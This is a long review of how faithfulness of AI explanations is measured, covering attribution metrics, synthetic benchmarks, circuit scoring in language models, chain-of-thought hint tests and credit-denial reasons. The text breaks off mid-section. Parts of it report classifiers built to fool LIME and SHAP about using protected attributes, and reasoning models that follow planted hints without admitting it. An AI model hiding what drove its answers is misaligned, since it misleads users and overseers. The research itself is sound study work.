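Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They also write that all four did worse on textured backgrounds, but region perturbation in fact improved slightly. A few images account for much of the enormous infidelity, and the worst one contributes more than a quarter of the total.

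The expected scores are the weak point. Region perturbation measures the average fall in output, which need not reach 1. The exact explanations of Edin and colleagues' two linear models scored only 0.75 and 0.90 on the same kind of measure.

The supposedly perfect explanation also defines importance differently from the measures. For example, a tree might check feature $A$ first. If $A$ is present, the output is 10 with $B$ and 14 without it. If $A$ is absent, the output is 10 with $C$ and 0 without it. When all combinations are equally common, the output averages 12 with $A$ and 5 without it. The check on $A$ separates the outputs best, so the tree's own explanation gives $A$ the most weight. For an input with all three features, the output is 10. Removing $A$ leaves it at 10, while removing $B$ raises it to 14, so by a removal measure, $A$ has no effect. The explanation and the measure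 both describe the tree accurately, so a score below 1 does not prove that the measure is wrong.

The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the definition of importance stayed the same. A black filler would be more visible against a textured background than a black one, which fits the earlier findings about imputers. However, the two scores come from different trees. A fairer test would check whether each measure gives the tree's explanation a better score than damaged copies of it, as Barr and colleagues did with shuffled explanations of a logistic regression.

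### One framework, two definitions of importance

Researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands and the University of Pisa have extended the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine explanation methods on three tasks:

- **Silhouettes.** The birds become black-and-white shapes. The benchmark drops three of the 50 species because they differed from others only in colour.
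- **Time series.** Each silhouette becomes a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers, the distances from its centre to successive points on its outline.
- **Tables.** Three features determine a yes-or-no label through a weighted sum of sines.

For silhouettes and time series, the ground truth is the fall in the model's output when a part of the bird disappears. For tables, it is the fall when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range. The main score, similarity, scales both attributions to add up to 1 and then sums the smaller of the two values for each feature, so a perfect match scores 1.

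| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, two variants for time series | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE, which derives rules from a local decision tree | – | – | 0.784 |

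The ground truth comes from the model, so it is not invalidated if the model is inaccurate. This matters for the time series, where the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.63.

Even when the right explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on how the tester compares explanations with it. On silhouettes, LIME came last by similarity but first by a second score, which checks whether pixels in the important parts rank above randomly chosen ones. LIME got 0.932 on that score, while saliency got 0.500, which is chance level. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but still does not assign the right importance to each part of the bird.

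The definition of ground truth nearly guarantees saliency's score of 0.980 on tables. It uses the change in output after one small step, which is practically the gradient, and saliency reports the gradient. On the toy model $f = 3A + B + 2C + 0D$, lowering each feature by one unit gives a ground truth of (3, 1, 2, 0), while setting each feature to zero gives (3, 5, 2, 0). Saliency has a similarity of 1.00 to the first and gradient times input has 0.67, and the two scores swap when the second is used. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP measure contributions relative to a reference input, so their lower scores on tables do not show that they misreport the model.

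*AGOP-IxG* has a similar problem. Its ground truth for nonlinear tables is input times gradient, and the method it proposes is a filtered version of input times gradient.

### The case for doing without ground truth

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, want to abandon such comparisons. They propose three principles for any measure:

1. **Local contextualization:** it should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
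2. **Model relativism:** it should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
3. **On-manifold evaluation:** its score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

Some benchmarks compare every explanation of a linear model with the model's weights. This violates the first principle because the weights are the same for every input. Image benchmarks that fix the correct region in advance violate the second, and measures that perturb the input, such as PGI, violate the third.

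Their own measure, AXE, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each input, it finds the $k$ rows in the dataset that are most similar on the top $n$ features alone. A vote among the model's outputs for those rows gives a prediction. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction matches the model's actual output.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with points in four clusters at the corners of a square. The model outputs 1 when $X_1$ is positive and ignores $X_2$. If an explanation names $X_1$, the nearest rows share the input's output and AXE is about 1. If it names $X_2$, the nearest rows come from both sides of zero and AXE is about 0.5. PGI could not distinguish the two explanations until its perturbations were large enough to cross zero, and by then many perturbed points were unlike the data.

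The main evidence for AXE comes from models built to mislead explanation methods. Each model uses only a protected attribute, favouring men in lending or white people in criminal justice, but is designed so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless feature instead. In ten such cases across three datasets, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. PGI did so in seven cases, and PGU, which perturbs the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant, did so in three. In one lending case, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while PGI scored them 0.03 and 0.15.

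Defenders of ground truth can fairly reply that this evidence is itself a ground-truth benchmark. Rawal and colleagues know which explanation is true only because the models use a single known feature. They therefore needed ground truth to show that AXE works, even though AXE can run without it.

Also, only some kinds of ground truth violate the first two principles. FunnyBirds satisfies both because it measures importance separately for each image and each network. It arguably satisfies the third too, because its networks train on birds with missing parts.

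AXE also has a weakness, because a feature can predict a model's output even when the model does not use it. In the two-lamp pictures, the centre lamp always matches the edge lamp, so an explanation that names the centre lamp would get a perfect AXE score even though the network ignores that lamp. Rawal and colleagues could answer that only artificial pictures would reveal the difference, and that their third principle excludes those. That answer is consistent, but it means that an auditor cannot use AXE to tell whether a model uses a protected attribute or something that always accompanies it.

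*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises a more general concern, close to Jacovi and Goldberg's, that if a model's correct explanation is already known, no other explanation is needed. This is true of the decision tree and the lamp detector, but researchers build such models to test methods they will then use on models nobody can understand by inspecting them.

### What a failure proves

Zhang and colleagues describe precisely what such a test can show. A general-purpose explanation method $\mathcal{A}$ claims to work on a whole class of models $\mathcal{F}$, which means that

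$$M(\mathcal{A}(f,D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $M$ scores the explanation against the ground truth, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable score. A single model whose explanation scores below $\gamma$ refutes the claim. Passing on a hundred models does not prove it, because the class contains many others.

A failure counts against a method only if the ground truth describes the model, not just the data, and the method is meant to compute what the ground truth defines. Kernel SHAP's 0.601 on tables does not meet the second condition. The clearest tests use a feature that the model certainly ignores. Definitions of importance based on gradients, removal or the path through a decision tree all give such a feature zero, so the choice between them does not affect the result. A measure fails if it ranks an explanation naming an ignored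 feature above one naming the feature the model uses, as PGI and PGU did on some of the deceptive models. AXE's tie between the two lamps is a milder failure.

A good result is harder to use because, as Hesse and colleagues concede, their synthetic birds do not represent natural images. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside benchmarks on real photographs, but most of those benchmarks remove pixels, which brings back the problems of choosing what to replace them with.

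## Language models: scoring circuits and written explanations

Attributions assign numbers to parts of an input, but researchers who study language models often want a different kind of explanation. Some look for the components inside the network that carry out a task, and others want an explanation in words. Scores for both kinds also depend on how the test is set up, partly for the same reasons as scores for attributions.

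### Switching off the rest of the network

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers say carries out a particular task. It usually consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word, and it often includes the connections between them. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". In 2023, Kevin Wang and four co-authors proposed a circuit to explain how it does this.

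To score a circuit's faithfulness, the tester switches off the rest of the model and measures how much performance remains. Here, performance is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". If the gap is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 75% of the full model's performance.

When a component is removed, later layers still need a value from it, so the tester must supply a replacement, as an imputer does. The replacement can be zero, the component's value on a noisy input, its average over similar sentences, or its value on one other sentence, which is called resampling. Zeros and noise can push the network far from its normal operation, much as grey patches do to an image classifier. Averages and resampled values keep it closer to normal, but they preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

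### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-scored the GPT-2 circuit in several ways. Wang's team had reported a score of 87% after replacing whole components with averages at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. Yet this version best matches the circuit as Wang's team described it. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the scores, as did replacing values at every word position.

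The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 10 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 9 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives a score of 99%, while computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 545%. The second procedure also gave much higher scores on the real circuit, where a few individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

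Other researchers' scores are hard to compare for the same reason. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two studies used the same one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuit scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where a score of 1 would mean the circuit matches the full model.

A replacement value can also add evidence, as some image fillers do. One of the re-tested circuits is for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every value was replaced with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model was never right, because those values were evidence for the wrong sport.

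A tiny network whose program is known exactly shows how the choice between resampling and zeros can change which circuit is correct. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters in the input. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit works without the connection. The circuit needs the connection only under the other method, because replacing the values with zeros erases the information. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and found that three search algorithms, all based on resampling, failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

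As with the black and grey fillers in the two-feature model, neither answer is a mistake. Using zeros tests for everything the network needs to produce the output, while resampling tests for what distinguishes this input from similar ones. The score has a clear meaning only if the researcher says which of these the circuit is meant to identify.

### A shared test for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise these choices with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its four tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 and small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Each input comes with fixed partner inputs that supply the replacement values. Teams upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on inputs the teams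 have not seen.

Testing on hidden inputs partly answers Zhou and Shah's objection that an explanation method can compute its own test score. A circuit is meant to explain a whole task, so it can fail on new examples, whereas a heatmap explains only one output and leaves no other examples to hold back for testing. Teams can still train directly for the score, though, and some methods are built to do this.

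The benchmark defines a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right answer, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used such scores for two different purposes, and they split the score accordingly. CPR is the average of $f$ over circuits of increasing size, so higher is better. CMD is the average distance of $f$ from 1, so lower is better. If one method's circuits score 1 at every size and another's score 1.5, the first wins on CMD (0 against 0.5) and the second on CPR (1.5 against 1). CMD suits someone who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the components that work against the right answer. CPR suits someone looking for the components that help.

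The best method overall used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. The replacement value used to find a circuit also mattered, as these results for the sentence-completion task show. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how well each method recovered that circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| How the method found its circuits | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen, CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
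|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Gradient estimate, values from partner inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, learned values | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Exact replacement, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

On GPT-2, searching for circuits with the same replacement values used in the test cut CMD to about a tenth. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the evaluation. On an artificial model whose circuit is known, however, the matching values did slightly worse than the others. Exact replacement had the best score on GPT-2 but failed to find the known circuit, possibly because the team could run it on only a few examples. Results from one artificial model are not conclusive, but these give little reason to assume that the circuit with the best CMD is the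 most accurate one.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have located a particular quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The tester replaces that 1 with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and checks whether the model now answers 32. Methods that were trained using the hypothesised algorithm did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable pieces, did no better than single neurons.

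### Few entries and no accepted standard

The benchmark had modest uptake at first. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used it. Three teams entered a total of eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating quantities. Many entries covered only some of the tasks and models.

The shared test made it possible to compare circuit methods, but it did not produce a single ranking. One entry averaged four existing methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. On the three pairings of task and model that both covered, the averaging entry always had the better CPR, but the other entry had the better CMD on two of them. On GPT-2, the averaging entry had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, compared with 1.89 and 0.02 for the other.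 The two measures evidently use different circuits, because circuits that average 2.43 cannot also lie within 0.03 of 1.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the field still had no accepted standard in November 2026. They describe incompatible metrics, hand-picked examples and missing baselines. They list the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark among several useful tests and propose a broader framework, which they call a starting point rather than a final answer.

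To score sufficiency, the framework sets everything outside the circuit to "some reference values", which it does not specify, and divides the circuit's performance by the full model's. Unlike the benchmark's formula, it does not first subtract the fully replaced model's score from both. If the full model scores 10, the fully replaced model 4 and the circuit 7, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.7 but its faithfulness in the benchmark is 0.5. Two teams could therefore follow respected advice and publish scores that are not comparable.

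### Can a reader predict the model?

A written explanation has no numbered features to delete. Researchers therefore often test whether a reader can use it to predict what the model will do on a related input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

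$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.2. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the benefit did not come only from general knowledge about the subject. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

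The choice of related inputs plays the role here that the imputer plays in removal tests. Mayne and colleagues say that the test's validity depends on this choice. If the inputs are too similar, the test misses how the model combines factors, and if they are too different, the reader needs knowledge that the explanation was not meant to provide. For most tasks, the team used real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs that removal tests create. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same before-and-after comparison with human readers as well as language models.

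Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested systems in which a language model runs explanation tools such as SHAP and then describes another model's behaviour in plain language. The systems explained three models that play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Training rewarded one model for finding diamonds and another for hoarding items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with one of these models, a game state and a question such as why the model crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword.

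The scoring has three steps:

1. A judge, which is itself a language model, reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each one names a change to the game state and the action that should follow.
2. The tester makes each change and runs the player.
3. The score is the share of predictions that come true.

The team's system, FAX, scored 0.46 for faithfulness. It drafts an explanation, tests the claims by changing the game state and running the player, and removes the claims that fail. The best alternative, a display of raw tool outputs, scored 0.20. A language model with no tools wrote fluent explanations, scoring 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Rewriting the draft without testing its claims gave 0.18, so the improvement did not come from better prose.

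Like Shapley values with a matching filler, FAX has an advantage because it checks its claims with the same kind of intervention that the test uses. An explanation that reports the results of those checks gives the judge easy predictions to make. On a separate set of tables, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that merely repeated a change from the explanation, but they counted such predictions in full in the game. They acknowledge that each explanation is tested on different questions and that adding a fixed set of game states would be useful.

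Scores also depend on the judge. With a smaller judge from the same family, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. FAX still ranked first, but two of the weaker systems swapped places. Even with the original judge, the same FAX explanations scored 0.40 in a second round. FAX's lead is large enough to keep it first despite these differences, but the order of the other systems is not reliable.

Another weakness is that, without a comparison like the one Mayne and colleagues make, a high score may reflect what the reader already knew. On the diabetes, credit and reoffending data, where chance is 0.5, the language model without tools had the highest score, 0.74. It had no access to the classifiers, but it could guess that high glucose makes a prediction of diabetes more likely. After the team removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, this score fell to 0.60 according to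 the tables, or 0.68 according to the text, while FAX's score went from 0.70 to 0.71.

### The same reasoning, judged three ways

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. A common test of whether this reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

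Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 such switches from 12 models and judged the same texts in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the texts that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. The last two methods also ranked the models differently:

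| Model | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, though with a different version of the model and different prompts.

Most of the disagreement is over what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model may write that a professor suggested B, and then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern search classifies this text as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it does not give the hint as a reason. For hints of this kind, the patterns and panel classified 883 texts as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 classified as unfaithful, and the reverse happened with only 2.

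Young considers both readings defensible. If faithfulness means correctly reporting what the model relied on, the stricter reading fits better, because these models had changed their answers to match the hint. Some may have switched for other reasons, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. But this does not show that Claude Sonnet 4 is a reliable judge. It counted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to a hint hidden in the question's metadata, and Young had no human labels to check its judgments against. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the texts, still uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its main measure.

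Other tests of written reasoning also have problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes measures based on a model's internal computation. It checks them against four language models' judgements of whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint, so the check depends on the same contested judgement. One of the measures was unreliable on its own. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures with human labels and finds that the measures fail on questions the model answers wrongly. Another test makes a model unlearn a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score considerably.

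As with attributions, each of these tests compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour under some alternative, and the choice of alternative affects the score. For circuits, a team can at least fix the replacement values, the inputs and the formula so that another laboratory can compute the same number. For written explanations, someone must also decide what the text claims before anyone can test it. In the hint experiments, the tester planted the influence and saw the answer change, which is close to having a ground truth, but the rate for a single model still varied by up to 30.6 percentage points depending on who read the text.

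## Credit denials: a setting that helps choose the measure

Young's judges disagreed about the same texts because they had different ideas of what counts as acknowledging a hint. Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega think that most disagreement between faithfulness measures is of this kind. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, they argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, but that this requirement is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims. They therefore expect several measures to coexist, and ask what could justify choosing one for a given setting. Their test case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit.

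### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues write many existing measures in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for the output to be explained. A measure consists of three choices, which together form the specification $\Sigma$. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison $\omega$. The rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, where higher is always better.

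| Measure | Altered inputs | Good result | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The output changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Larger attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
| AOPC, deletion score | Top features removed, in growing sets | The output falls | Mean |
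| Sufficiency | Only highlighted features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion score | Top features restored, in growing sets | The output is high | Mean |

In this form, comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in which comparisons they make. Infidelity differs from both in its comparisons and in its rule for what counts as a good result.

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations, each measure strictly prefers a different explanation. In their example, a model with four features outputs 20 when all four are present, and each explanation highlights two of them.

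| Highlighted features | Output with only these kept | Output with these removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. A third scores best on infidelity when the tester removes one feature at a time. These removals lower the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has a perfect infidelity of 0. But its top two features (features 1 and 2) score worse than both pairs in the table on sufficiency (19) and comprehensiveness (14).

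A single reversal makes two measures rank-non-equivalent, so rank-non-equivalence doesn't measure how often they disagree in practice. Deletion and insertion were already rank-non-equivalent in the dog detector example, which had only four features.

### A contested idea, an unfinished one, or a faulty instrument

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. People may disagree about the concept itself, as they do about fairness. They may share a concept that is too general to apply until someone fills in the details. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors, in which case their results should converge as the instruments improve.

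They choose incomplete specification for two reasons. First, all eight measures they rewrite evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which suggests a shared standard of accuracy. Second, each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as its original version does, which they take to show that the measures define different quantities rather than estimate one quantity with different errors.

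Both reasons are weaker than they look. The measures share a standard partly because the functional admits only those that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. This excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. It also excludes tests that compare explanations with each other, which assume either that models making the same predictions reason in the same way or that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. These are two of the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind the early literature. People who think a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation also have a rival idea of faithfulness, and no comparison of scores would satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues mention this rival idea and limit their conclusion to attributions and highlighted features.

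The exact rewriting doesn't rule out measurement error either. We can write exact formulas for the height of the mercury in one thermometer and the electrical resistance in another. These quantities differ, but both thermometers are meant to measure temperature.

A separate argument that does not depend on the functional is more convincing. An explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a heatmap does not have one. Highlighting features 2 and 3 could mean that the model needs them or that they are enough on their own. In the example, the evidence that the highlighted features are enough is stronger for 2 and 3 than for 3 and 4, but the evidence that the model needs them is weaker. Better measurement would not settle which meaning is intended.

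### Where the imputer belongs

The distinction matters most for the imputer, which has caused much of the disagreement so far. Shanklin and colleagues only partly classify it, writing that the reference used for removal can be a matter of specification or of measurement, depending on the setting and method.

Whether the filler's effect counts as an error depends on whether the filler is part of the claim. In the earlier two-feature model, black and mid-grey fillers gave opposite rankings that were both correct, so the choice of filler determines what is being claimed. But if a tester wants to know what the model would output without the information in a patch, and uses black only as a convenient stand-in, then a drop caused by the strangeness of the black patch is an error that a better filler should reduce.

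The example of the husky in the snow shows why this question has to come first. An inpainting model that paints the snow back in may estimate quite accurately what the classifier would output if the patch were unknown and the rest of the picture visible. It is unsuitable only for estimating what the classifier would output if there were no snow. Picard and colleagues' objection to inpainting therefore applies only to claims about the snow's absence, and better inpainting would not resolve it.

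Most papers that report a deletion score don't state which claim the score is meant to support, so when two rankings conflict, readers often can't tell whether either is wrong.

### What readers take an explanation to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They studied text models in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor had no other input.

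But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the words it highlights, for instance by highlighting the start of a review if it is positive and the end if it is negative. The predictor could then use these positions and ignore what the words mean. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the highlighted positions alone. For one such model of film reviews, this classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in the training prevented the predictor from using the positions, though this result does not prove that it did.

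They proposed adding the reader's expectations to the requirement. Readers might take a highlight to mean that the words support the decision, that they are sufficient for it, or that the model chose them before deciding. A faithful explanation should be accurate under the meaning people naturally give it, which may depend on whether they want to dispute a decision, debug a model or take advice.

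Shanklin and colleagues agree that everything depends on the claim, but ask what justifies attributing one claim rather than another. That seems the better question when an explanation has an official purpose. Rejected applicants may well assume that fixing the problems named in a letter will get them the loan. A survey could confirm this assumption, but it could not establish that the lender ought to promise this in the letter.

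### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

US law comes close to requiring that explanations of credit denials be faithful. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives its principal reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and does not allow the lender to leave out a principal reason.

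However, the interpretation gives lenders a lot of discretion. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scoring system can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results.

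*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. It warns that turning the example methods into a formula could suggest false precision, since legal terms are often left vague for later interpretation.

The duty to give reasons has survived recent policy changes. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In April 2026, it published a rule that removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three major changes, and none of them concerns this duty.

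### How Wells Fargo researchers proposed to pick the reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Wells Fargo, proposes a procedure for explaining credit denials based on models that predict default. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares the rejected applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score means a higher risk.

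In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a delinquency (a late payment) raises an applicant's score by 3 compared with the reference, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) raise it by 4, but only in combination. The total difference is 9.5.

The procedure starts from the reference profile, switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value, and records each change in the score. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order. Delinquency always adds 3 and inquiries always add 2.5. Whichever of history and utilisation is switched second adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 2. If the notice has room for two reasons, it lists delinquency and inquiries.

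Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on a neural network trained on simulated credit card data. One rejected applicant had a 29.4% predicted risk of default. Credit age accounted for 59.5% of the difference from the reference, and inquiries in the past 12 months for 31.2%.

Grouping related variables can change the reasons given for a denial. For a second applicant, the two largest contributions came from the number of accounts past due (1.850) and the amount past due (1.712), with credit age third (1.565). The team then combined all the past-due variables into one factor because they are highly correlated, and credit age rose to second. A two-reason notice would include credit age only after the grouping, although the model and the applicant are the same.

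### Which approved applicant?

Nair and colleagues say "any reference point will work" for their method. They mention using the best values of each variable, which they call common practice, or the nearest point at which the lender would approve the loan. In their demonstration, they used the 75th percentile of each variable, a profile with a 1.6% risk of default.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it. One of the two methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Congress also wanted applicants to learn from the notices where they fell short, which is easier if they are compared with someone who barely qualified.

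In the demonstration, the lender would approve any applicant with a risk of 25% or less. The first applicant's log-odds were 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold. So about 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up lay between the reference and the threshold, where the lender would have approved the loan anyway.

The legal argument is weaker than the other two, though. The official interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the threshold but does not require one.

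Such a reference does not settle the reasons for a denial either. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared simulated rejected applicants with people who had only just passed. (Agus Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) They compared each applicant with 50 of these people, chosen either at random or because the model's decision trees treated them most like the applicant. Switching between the two selection methods changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants.

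One applicant had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 and revolving credit, such as credit cards, contributed −0.07, because the group's average utilisation was also 53%. Everyone in the more similar group had a delinquency too, but their average utilisation was 27%. Compared with this group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large.

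Because they had written the simulation, they could also compare the fitted model with the true risk formula. With the reference group held fixed, the two gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of applicants. The choice of reference group therefore affected the reasons considerably more than the model's imperfect fit did.

Both groups consist of people who only just passed, so the setting narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle it. "Substantially similar" results are also hard to define when these two reasonable versions of one method disagree on a third of applicants.

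### Sharing out a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues also examine how to treat factors that act together. They prove that naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions is the same as maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. To compute it, the tester resets groups of factors to their reference values and correlates the fall in the score with the share of the named factors in each group, giving the smallest and largest groups the most weight. In the credit example, this correlation is 0.69 for the notice that names delinquency and inquiries.

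Other measures would choose other notices:

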